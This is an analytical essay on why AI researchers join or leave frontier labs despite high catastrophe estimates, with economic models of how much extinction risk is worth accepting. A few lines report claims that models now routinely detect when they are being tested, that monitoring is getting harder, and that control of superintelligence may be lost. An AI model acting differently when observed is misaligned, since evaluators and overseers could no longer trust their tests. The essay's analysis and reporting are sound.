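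*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both responded favorably. The Trump administration, however, rejected calls for a slowdown, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), which quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### Predictions of five explanations

There are at least five explanations for why people build something they or their colleagues describe as so dangerous. These explanations lead us to expect different people to join and leave, and different requests to governments.

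| Explanation | Who joins | Who leaves | Requests to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk estimates | People who think catastrophe unlikely | People whose estimates rise | Few, since there is little to fear |
| High risk appetite | People who see the danger and want the gain | Few, unless the risk becomes very high | Nothing that would delay the gain for long |
| High baseline risk | Worried people who distrust rivals | People who stop believing that their work lowers the risk | Limits that bind every company |
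| Pay and equity | People to whom the offer is worth most | People who have already received their shares | Rules that protect the company's value |
| Fear as marketing | People who privately think the risk is low | Nobody at personal cost | Rules that hold back smaller rivals |

Several explanations can be true of the same company, and even of the same person.

### Low estimates, one model at a time

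A low risk estimate is enough to explain LeCun's career, but not why Hubinger stays. Coxon's claim that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes is harder to check. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" two days before the resignation, and its chief research officer also signed the July statement. But the claim could still be true, because a company's leaders may worry more than most of its staff.

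Some departures fit this explanation. Hinton had believed that general AI was decades away, and he left Google as he was revising that view. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point came from both the growing difficulty of monitoring models and the pressure to win the race. Axios' *Scoop* also quotes him as saying that models now routinely know when researchers are testing them. Someone whose risk estimate had just risen past their limit might well say something similar, though Coxon did not give a number for his estimate or his limit.

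Hubinger's two estimates, low for current models and above 10% for the decade, suggest another way low estimates could matter. Suppose a company will build ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone with Ada's limit of 2% could approve every model, because each is within the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%. An engineer can therefore think the total risk is far too high, yet never work on a single model risky enough to make them resign.

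### Appetite and the promised cures

Amodei expects a large gain from AI. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. A person with hopes like these will accept a higher risk.

Amodei's call for a slower pace is compatible with a high limit on the risk he would accept. Ben puts the risk at 15% and values success at 1.25. If a delay would cut the risk to 10%, he should want it as long as it reduces the value of success by less than about 6%. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he could favor a slower pace even if his limit were as high as Ben's.

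In November, Amodei published a sequel. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains why he still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. Only the point about authoritarian states concerns baseline risk. The benefits are a reason for a high risk limit, and the belief that AI can be built safely is a reason for a low risk estimate.

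He also objects to treating the danger as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability. He argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". His 25% may therefore describe the whole world, including companies he considers careless, and he may expect a much lower risk if everyone worked as he would like Anthropic to. If so, an observer who treats 25% as his estimate for a well-run project would overstate his risk appetite.

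### How baseline risk imitates appetite

Ada still has a limit of 2%. Success is worth 1.02 to her, the present course 1, and catastrophe 0. But she no longer thinks staying out is safe, because other companies will go ahead without her. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% if she stays out and 20% if she joins the most careful company. Staying out is then worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and joining is worth 0.80 × 1.02 = 0.816, so she joins.

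She now works on a technology that she thinks has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Anyone who hears this and assumes that staying out is safe will conclude that her limit is above 20%, at least ten times its real value.

With a baseline risk of b, a person joins if their estimate p is below

b + t × (1 − b).

For Ada, this comes to 26.5%. Ben, who has no baseline risk, would refuse to join at anything above his limit of 20%. Ada, the more cautious of the two, can therefore accept a larger total risk.

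The calculation assumes that if Ada stays out and nothing goes wrong, life continues as before. If rivals will build the technology anyway, their success would bring her the same benefits, so staying out is worth 0.75 × 1.02, or 0.765, and she still joins. U_good now appears on both sides and cancels out, so her limit no longer matters. She should join whenever she thinks joining lowers the risk, however slightly.

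Ada's attitude to gambles has not changed. Her 25% depends on whether rivals will build the technology and how careful they will be, so it is a belief about other people. If governments enforced a halt on all her rivals and the baseline risk fell to zero, she would resign, because 20% is ten times the risk she would accept. Ben, who estimates the risk at 15%, would keep working. Such a halt would show the difference between them, but nobody has been able to run this test.

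The companies' public statements often follow Ada's logic. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees this as a trap rather than hypocrisy, because any company that stops gives the lead to the people who worry least.

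High baseline risk also best explains the requests to governments. Someone who fears careless rivals wants rules that bind those rivals too, and both the July statement and Amodei's plan are about coordination. High baseline risk can also explain why worried people keep joining the companies. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He expected that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it.

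But a company with a high risk appetite, or one that mainly wants revenue, could also argue that its rivals are worse.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasons in unusual detail. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of playing an important part in this.

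Carlsmith did not think that better medicine and faster growth justified the risk. He thought this was probably true even for someone entirely selfish, because that person would be better off waiting a few years for people to learn how to build superintelligence safely. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to develop it was that someone else might develop it anyway. He warned that people can abuse this argument, for example if their real motive is to be "part of the action".

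By his own account, Carlsmith's estimate was above his limit, and he would have wanted everyone to stop if they could. He supported global restrictions on superintelligence until researchers understand it far better. His views are much closer to Ada's in the baseline example than to Ben's.

Carlsmith's decision also shows that the example of Ada leaves out the difference between a company's effect on the world and an employee's. Ada compares the risk with and without her, and assumes that she helps in proportion to how careful her company is. Carlsmith asked separately whether Anthropic was good for the world and whether his own work there would be. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, since he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without the company. But he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he noted that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's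 staff would otherwise be doing. He also thought some people could be right to work there on safety even if the company did more harm than good.

Part of Carlsmith's case for Anthropic was that it might do the right thing at a critical moment, such as publicizing a danger or dropping out of the race. But he was wary of relying on this when the right thing would cripple the company commercially.

The essay is especially useful because it records what he believed before he started the job. But he is not a typical recruit. He had studied AI risk for years and believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median leader or staff member at Anthropic.

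### Selection for distrust of rivals

Low-estimate selection can act on baseline beliefs too. When someone joins to reduce the risk, their decision depends on how much they think joining will change it. Suppose five engineers agree that the risk is about 20% but disagree about the effect of joining. The first expects it to lower the risk by five percentage points, the second to lower it by two, the third to leave it the same, the fourth to raise it by two, and the fifth to raise it by five. If the true effect is zero, their average estimate is correct. But only the first two join, and on average they believe that they are reducing the risk by 3.5 points.

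These two may be cautious people with high risk estimates, so a survey of their total estimates alone would not reveal any optimism. But they underestimate how risky the world is with them in it compared with the world without them, either because they overrate their own company or because they think too badly of its rivals.

Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

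Amodei describes how this kind of selection could happen, although he presents it as a strength. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He thinks this pushes those companies to adopt the practice. Recruiting this way would also fill Anthropic with people who believe it is more responsible than its competitors. They may be right, but their agreement is poor evidence of it, since people who disagreed were more likely to work elsewhere.

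### Many careful entrants

Even if every entrant is right about its own effect, the entrants together can raise the risk. Suppose two careful companies are deciding whether to build advanced AI. If neither does, development elsewhere is slow and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If only one does, it starts a race and the risk is 25%. If both do, they share safety research and push each other towards better practices, and the risk is 20%.

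| | Other company stays out | Other company enters |
|---|---|---|
| **This company stays out** | 10% | 25% |
| **This company enters** | 25% | 20% |

Each company expects the other to enter, and correctly calculates that its own entry lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. So both enter, which doubles the risk compared with neither entering. Neither can fix this by leaving on its own, because that would raise the risk to 25%. But if both could be sure the other would stay out, neither would have a reason to enter.

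Coxon's complaint was partly about this. He accepted that Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but thought a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before it accepts the race. People who treat the other company's entry as fixed can talk themselves out of looking for the 10% outcome.

Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, and that a cautious company cannot change their minds by setting an example. In that case the 10% box is not available, and the choice really is between 25% and 20%. How far this is true may depend on the stage of the race. Google, which had invented the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, did not fully commit to large language models until OpenAI had released ChatGPT and shown how popular they could be. Rivals that a company now considers unstoppable may have entered the race partly because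 of what the company or its founders did earlier.

Amodei acknowledges part of this problem. He writes that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### Pay and equity

Marks listed commercial pressure as one reason companies continue, and money can also keep individual employees from leaving. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, because employees must stay for six before they own any. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation, although he still had shares in OpenAI.

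His case shows that equity doesn't keep everyone from resigning, but it is weak evidence about people with more to lose. If equity keeps people in their jobs, resignations over safety should be more common after the shares have vested. Axios observes that earlier critics who left, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably did own their shares. This fits the explanation, but people who have worked somewhere for years have also had more time to become worried.

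Shares, like a salary, can raise the level of risk an employee will accept. But shares also lose value if the company slows down or leaves the race, so they give employees a reason to oppose caution at work, even those who would have joined without them.

Carlsmith discussed this conflict of interest with readers in the comments below his essay. He decided to accept equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. He acknowledged that employees who own shares could lose a great deal if Anthropic dropped out of the race, especially its leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. If Marks is right that senior staff are also the most concerned, both concern and the financial incentive to continue increase with seniority.

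Employees who plan to give their shares away have a similar conflict. One of them wrote in the same discussion that Anthropic matches its early employees' donations of equity three to one, on up to half of their shares. Someone who wants to fund good causes may care about the share price as much as someone who wants to keep the money.

Companies' requests to governments do not settle how much money matters. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A person who fears careless rivals would want this, but it would also suit the owner of a leading company. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

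### Fear as marketing

Critics suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic exaggerate the danger of AI to make their products seem powerful and to invite regulation that would favor the largest firms. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. If the critics are right, the leaders' true risk estimates are lower than their stated ones, and we can't use the stated ones to infer how much risk they would accept. The critics' view is therefore a version of the low-estimate explanation in which people also misreport their estimates.

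It predicts that people sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite, and Axios' reporters say the dozens of insiders they talked to over several months sounded increasingly spooked. Resigning before one's shares vest also means giving up money, which people are unlikely to do to advertise a former employer. Hubinger's post seems even less suitable as an advertisement, since few customers or investors want to hear that a company has no plan for controlling its future products. Public warnings can also be used against the companies in court, and campaigners have since cited them in a lawsuit.

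Some of the people with the most to gain from enthusiasm about AI don't talk this way either. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, has said he never worries about the technology.

*Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports a test proposed by the investor Azeem Azhar. If Anthropic sincerely believes in the risk, Azhar wrote, the risk should appear in the document that the company files before selling shares. Leaving it out would be hard to reconcile with Hubinger's statement, but including it would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes, because companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

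The companies may still use fear to their advantage. A sincere warning can also be good publicity, and a company can choose which of its employees' fears to amplify.

### Who remains

The effect of departures like Coxon's on the remaining group depends on why people leave. Suppose four researchers all put the risk at 15%, and the highest risks they will accept are 16%, 20%, 24% and 40%, an average of 25%. Bad news then raises everyone's estimate to 18%. The researcher with the 16% limit resigns, and the average limit of the other three is 28%. The group has become more willing to take risks, although nobody in it has changed their attitude to risk.

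This is risk-appetite selection through attrition, and it could be happening at Anthropic. But Coxon agreed with his colleagues about the stakes and disagreed about whether the race justified going ahead. He did not say he would accept less risk than they would. If people leave over this disagreement, those who remain will on average think worse of their rivals, or better of their own company's influence, and their average limit on acceptable risk may stay the same. It could even fall if the person who left had an unusually high limit but no longer believed the work was helping.

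Attrition might also explain some of what Marks observed about senior staff. If worried people with low limits leave early unless they believe rivals are worse, the worried people who remain after many years will tend to have high limits or a high estimate of the baseline risk. However, senior staff may simply know more about unreleased models, and Anthropic's founders were already worried when they left OpenAI to start the company. Marks gave no figures, so the strength of the pattern is unknown.

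A single resignation hardly changes how cautious a company's staff are on average, but Coxon's was one of several. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists earlier resignations over safety, including those of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company to develop superintelligence. Their departures may have made OpenAI's remaining staff less cautious on average, but both of these worried people stayed in the field. Coxon had also changed companies once before he left the industry.

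## Economic models of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% may keep building AI because they think rivals would be worse. But economists and philosophers have also calculated how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for AI's possible benefits if there were no rivals and everyone agreed on the risk. Their answers range from about 0.001% to 97%, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of wealth and of a longer life.

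### Growth at a risk of 1% a year

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models an AI that makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times as fast as in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure Jones made up for illustration. A planner who wants the best for everyone decides how many years to use the AI. If people survive, they keep the standard of living they have reached when its use ends.

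The planner should continue for another year if the growth is worth more than the risk. That comparison depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones puts at about $250,000 in the United States, where the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Growth of 10% is worth more than that, so the planner starts.

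As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops accepting extinction risk when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% risk of extinction then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion.

| Coefficient | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
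|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With a coefficient of 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. The planner would choose to stop at these totals, well before the whole gamble becomes worse than doing nothing. If the only choice were between 94 years of use and none, a planner with a coefficient of 1 would still take the 94 years, at a 61% total risk of extinction.

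The risk estimate matters just as much. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so the planner never starts with any of the three coefficients.

### The ceiling on utility

A simpler gamble shows why risk aversion has such a large effect. If AI offers a single rise in consumption at a single risk of extinction, the highest acceptable risk is the gain from success divided by the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes. In this example, death has a value of 0 and present life has a value of 6, which matches Jones's value for a year of life.

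With a coefficient of 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 to utility, however rich people already are. A fiftyfold rise adds 3.9, which raises the value of life from 6 to 9.9. The limit on acceptable extinction risk is therefore 3.9/9.9, or about 39%.

With a coefficient of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is 6 today and would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled, 6.9 if it grew tenfold and 6.98 if it grew fiftyfold, but it never reaches 7. Because no increase in consumption can add as much as 1 to utility, the extinction risk worth taking cannot exceed 1/7, or about 14%.

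| Coefficient | Limit for a doubling | Limit for a fiftyfold rise | Limit for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% | anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |

People with coefficients of 1 and 2 hardly disagree about a doubling of living standards, but they do disagree about the enormous gains that enthusiasts expect from AI.

The limit also depends on how much people value being alive. With a coefficient of 2, someone who thinks a year of life is worth three years of consumption would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for unlimited wealth, while someone who thinks it is worth twelve years would accept less than 8%.

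It is hard to say which coefficient of risk aversion is right for a decision like this. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably covers reasonable estimates, and prefer values above 1. Jones also favors values above 1, because he finds it unappealing that a planner with a lower value would risk almost certain annihilation for unlimited consumption. The Dutch entrepreneurs who gambled for €300 had coefficients of about 0 to 0.21. A coefficient of 0.2 would justify an 82% risk of extinction for a fiftyfold rise in consumption, which is a good reason not to apply results from small bets to decisions about extinction.

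### Longer lives

The benefit of wealth reaches a ceiling because each extra dollar matters less than the last. In Jones's second model, AI may also cure diseases, and extra years of life don't lose value in this way. The planner faces a single extinction risk at the start and compares using the AI with never using it. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once, and people may live for 200 years.

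| Coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 and unlimited consumption, the highest extinction risk worth taking is half the 14% in the simpler gamble. The limit is lower because ordinary growth would still raise living standards without AI, bringing people much of the remaining gain.

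With a coefficient of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy raises the limit far more than unlimited wealth does. Jones counts each year 1% less than the year before, and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so the future is worth 50 years of present life. Halving the chance of dying to 0.5% doubles life expectancy and makes the future worth about 67 years. For that change alone, with no extra wealth, the limit would be 1 − 50/67, or about 25%.

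Two people with a coefficient of 2 can therefore agree that the risk is 20% and that AI will make everyone much richer, but still make opposite choices because only one of them expects AI to double lifespans.

### A stricter planner, and leaders who continue

Growiec and Prettner get much lower limits for wealth alone. With a coefficient of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year, their planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. The limit is about 0.001% with a coefficient of 2 and 45% with a coefficient of 1.

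The lowest figures depend on an assumption about how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, present life has more than 99% of the value of the best possible life, so AI could add almost nothing. This also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Using Jones's value in the same calculation raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

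A builder willing to accept a very high risk of extinction should still want to spend heavily on safety. Even with a coefficient of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would give up about 87% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

Growiec and Prettner note that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned risks of about 10% to 25% while continuing to develop AI. They expect a few political leaders and chief executives to decide whether to deploy it, and think these people's careers and public appearances suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Humanity could then behave as if it were much less cautious than the average person.

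However, careers and public appearances are weak evidence of how risk-averse someone is. In Jones's model, someone with an ordinary risk-aversion coefficient of 2 who expects 200-year lives would accept a 29% risk, which is more than Amodei's 25%, and Amodei does expect AI to cure most major diseases. Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that competition may leave leaders feeling forced to gamble, which is the baseline explanation. Their description of "unabated" development dates from April 2026, before Amodei and others publicly asked for a slower pace.

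The worry about a few people choosing for everyone doesn't depend on why those people have high limits. If a leader's limit is 29% because he expects to live to 200, everyone else still faces the risk he finds acceptable.

### Surgery for people now alive

The strongest case for accepting a large risk also relies on the prospect of longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die soon without the operation. Similarly, almost everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

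Bostrom adopts what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it lengthens the average life as long as

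(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

In the 97% figure, a year in the distant future has the same weight as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, Bostrom's medium value, the 40 years are worth about 18 present years and the 1,400 years about 33, so the limit falls to 44%.

Bostrom recognises that, apart from discounting, people may value each extra year of life less than the one before. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. In some calculations he therefore lets the value of extra years decline gradually, using a coefficient of 0.26 from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk only from 97% to 93%. For someone who valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, the limit would be 50%.

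Bostrom suggests that people who think about seventy years of life is enough are probably thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

### The cost of waiting

A patient might also postpone surgery until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom calculates that, without discounting, if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%.

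The first delay is short because the gains and losses from waiting nearly cancel. A year of research lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Launching immediately would have an 80% chance of success, so the chance of dying and missing a successful launch is also about two percentage points. If research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, waiting isn't worthwhile even when the risk is 50%.

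Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his later calculations, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not think the calculations alone justify any particular policy, and he warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards militaries or less careful countries.

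Other medical progress could also favor waiting, because people who expected to live much longer without superintelligence would have more time to wait for a safer version. A participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* proposed cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-aging medicine would favor waiting, but thought few people would choose to be frozen.

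The calculations also leave out outcomes worse than death. Another participant feared that powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else forever. If such a future were as bad as present life is good, U_bad would be −6 instead of 0. With a coefficient of 2, the highest limit for wealth alone would drop from 14% to about 8%.

### Consent

A heart patient can decide for herself whether to take a risk, but people could not opt out of the risks of superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects to imposing a 95% chance of death on everyone in exchange for radical life extension, even if someone has calculated that it would be in their interests. He thinks respecting people's preferences requires informed consent.

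Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, similarly objected in the online discussion that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that one can analyse a patient's options while leaving the decision to the patient. That is a fair defense of the analysis, but it doesn't settle who decides when the decision affects eight billion people.

The risk a group will accept depends on how it makes decisions, even if its members and their values stay the same. If five people would accept risks of up to 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 20% from a project, the group's limit is 2% when all five must agree, 6% when a majority decides, and 20% when anyone may go ahead alone.

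If everyone must consent, a dying woman who would gladly accept a 20% risk loses her chance of a cure when the most cautious person in the world refuses. This is a good argument against giving everyone a veto, but it doesn't justify a company acting on its own risk limit without asking anyone, since a majority might also refuse.

### Future generations

Bostrom's calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of a random 10% of people. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, but humanity survives in the second. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people consider extinction worse.

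Suppose the remaining lives of everyone now alive are worth 1 in total, and superintelligence would raise this to 35, as in Bostrom's simplest case. The highest extinction risk worth taking is then 34/35, or about 97%. If future generations are worth another 1,000 whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, the limit falls to 34/1,035, or about 3%.

Future people might also benefit from AI, though. Jones lowered his discount rate so that the future counted for more, and looked again at unlimited consumption with a coefficient of 2. Without longer lives, the limit fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. With longer lives, it rose from 30% to 91%, because people in every later generation would also live longer.

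The 91% figure depends on the choice being between using AI now and never using it. If people could develop it safely a century later, most future generations would get the longer lives anyway and would gain little from an early launch. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extends Jones's model by giving the planner the option of pausing. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that pausing was best in some cases.

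Bostrom deliberately set future generations aside and does not claim that a person-affecting view is the whole of morality. Kulveit replied that people alive today also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom had considered family ties and thought they might roughly cancel out, because people who want more time for their children may also want a cure in time for their parents.

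Oliver Habryka, another critic, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. His answer seems right, and even a modest concern for future people can substantially lower the limit on acceptable risk when the future may be very long.

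### Who receives the gains

The models mostly assume that everyone shares in the new wealth. With a coefficient of 2, a fiftyfold rise in everyone's consumption justifies a risk of up to 14%. If half the population becomes a hundred times richer and the other half gets nothing, average consumption rises by about the same amount, but the average limit falls to less than 8%, because those who get nothing would be taking the risk for no reward.

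Poorer people would have the most to gain if they did receive a share. In Jones's model, someone with a coefficient of 2 who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited wealth, twice the average American's limit. However, the model fails at low levels of consumption. It implies that life on less than about $5,700 a year is worse than death, but a large part of humanity lives on less than that and wants to go on living.

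Bostrom similarly argues that old, sick and poor people should usually want superintelligence sooner than young, healthy and comfortable people do. He adds that if the people in charge are neither very old nor very sick, they might keep postponing the launch.

By this reasoning, well-paid engineers in their twenties should be among the more cautious people in the world. If they turn out to have unusually high limits, something else must explain it.

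### Private and social limits

A builder may also accept more risk than society would because the builder counts fewer losses. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. A selfish builder may hope to gain centuries of life and can lose only one lifetime, while humanity would also lose all future generations.

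Money alone does less to raise the risk a selfish person will accept. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even a founder who expected unlimited wealth for himself would accept no more than a 14% risk of death. Someone who accepts 25% must either be less risk-averse or also value something else, such as a longer life, fame or the good of others. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want AGI sooner than their interest in staying alive would justify.

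Binder concludes from the gap between private and social limits that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose only Ben can build a certain system, and it carries a 30% risk. His limit is 20%, so he doesn't build it. A new technique then halves the risk to 15%, so Ben builds it, and humanity now faces a 15% risk instead of none.

### Selection when everyone agrees about the risk

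Suppose 1,000 engineers know that a project carries a 10% risk of extinction, and none of them is worried about rivals. The highest risk each would accept comes from Jones's model.

| Engineers | Coefficient | Expected gain | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 10% growth | 2% | stay out |
| 300 | 2 | 10% growth | 5% | stay out |
| 80 | 2 | 10% growth and 200-year lives | 29% | join |
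| 20 | about 1 | 10% growth | 35% | join |

The average limit is about 6% among all the engineers and 30% among the 100 who join, so the people on the project would accept about five times as much risk as the average engineer. This happens even though nobody has misjudged the risk or been careless, and each engineer could defend their decision with a published economic model. The survey of national security experts suggests that real limits vary at least as much as these.

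Selection becomes stronger as the known risk increases. At a risk of 1%, everyone joins and there is no selection. At 3%, the 400 engineers with the highest limits join, and their average limit is 11%. At 30%, only the 20 with a limit of 35% join.

In this example, 80 of the 100 who join are exactly as risk-averse as the 300 engineers with a limit of 5%. They have higher limits only because they expect AI to double lifespans. This counts as risk-appetite selection because their limits are higher, but those limits depend on a belief about AI's benefits that could be wrong. People who overestimate the benefits are more likely to join, as are people who underestimate the danger. If those 80 learned that AI would not lengthen lives, their limit would fall to 5% and they would resign, while the other 20 would stay.

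## Remedies for low estimates: hazard labels and outside reviews

An engineer who joined a project because she underestimated its danger may leave when she learns the true risk. In the early 1980s, economists tested this idea in the chemical industry by showing workers warning labels for substances they might have to handle.

### Four warning labels

In *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) surveyed 335 workers at four chemical plants. Each worker first estimated the job's yearly probability of injury. The researchers then showed the worker one of four chemical labels, said that the labeled chemical would replace the ones the worker handled, and asked for a new estimate. They also asked how much extra pay the worker would need and whether the worker would stay in the job.

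One label was for sodium bicarbonate (baking soda), a harmless comparison. The others were for chloroacetophenone (an industrial chemical that makes the eyes water), asbestos and TNT. Viscusi (1996) reports the average answers in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*.

| Label | Workers | Yearly risk before the label | Yearly risk after the label | Extra yearly pay required (1982 dollars) |
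|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium bicarbonate | 31 | 12% | 6% | $0 |
| Chloroacetophenone | 106 | 10% | 18% | $1,919 |
| Asbestos | 102 | 9% | 26% | $2,996 |
| TNT | 96 | 10% | 31% | $5,158 |

Of the workers who saw the TNT label, 73% said they would quit if they got no extra pay.

These were only stated intentions, and a worker who hopes for a raise has a reason to threaten to leave. But people also seem to act this way. Viscusi writes in *Risk Perceptions in Regulation, Tort Liability, and the Market* that a third of all resignations in manufacturing come from workers who discover how risky their job is and decide that the pay is too low. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects to this line of research because real labor markets usually have unemployment, which can keep people in jobs they consider too dangerous. Experienced AI researchers presumably find it easier to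 leave.

Because the survey asked about both danger and pay, we can separate the workers' risk estimates from their attitude to risk. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives a price per additional injury of about $24,000 for chloroacetophenone, $18,000 for asbestos and $25,000 for TNT. The workers wanted almost three times as much extra pay for TNT as for chloroacetophenone, but about the same amount per injury. The labels changed how dangerous they thought the job was, but hardly changed how much extra pay they would accept for a given danger.

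Workers differ in how much extra pay they require to accept a risk. Viscusi cites research in which smokers who did not wear seat belts accepted about $26,000 in extra wages per expected injury, while non-smokers who wore them required about $83,000. At those rates, the smokers would require about $5,500 to accept the added risk that workers perceived from the TNT label, and the non-smokers about $17,500. An employer who offered everyone $6,000 would keep the smokers and lose the non-smokers, even though both groups had read and believed the same label.

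### Ada and Ben learn the true risk

Suppose someone convinces both Ada and Ben that the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Ada's estimate rises from 1% to 10%, well above her limit of 2%, so she leaves. Ben's estimate falls from 15% to 10%, so he stays with a better conscience, and the value of joining rises for him from about 1.06 to about 1.13 (0.90 × 1.25).

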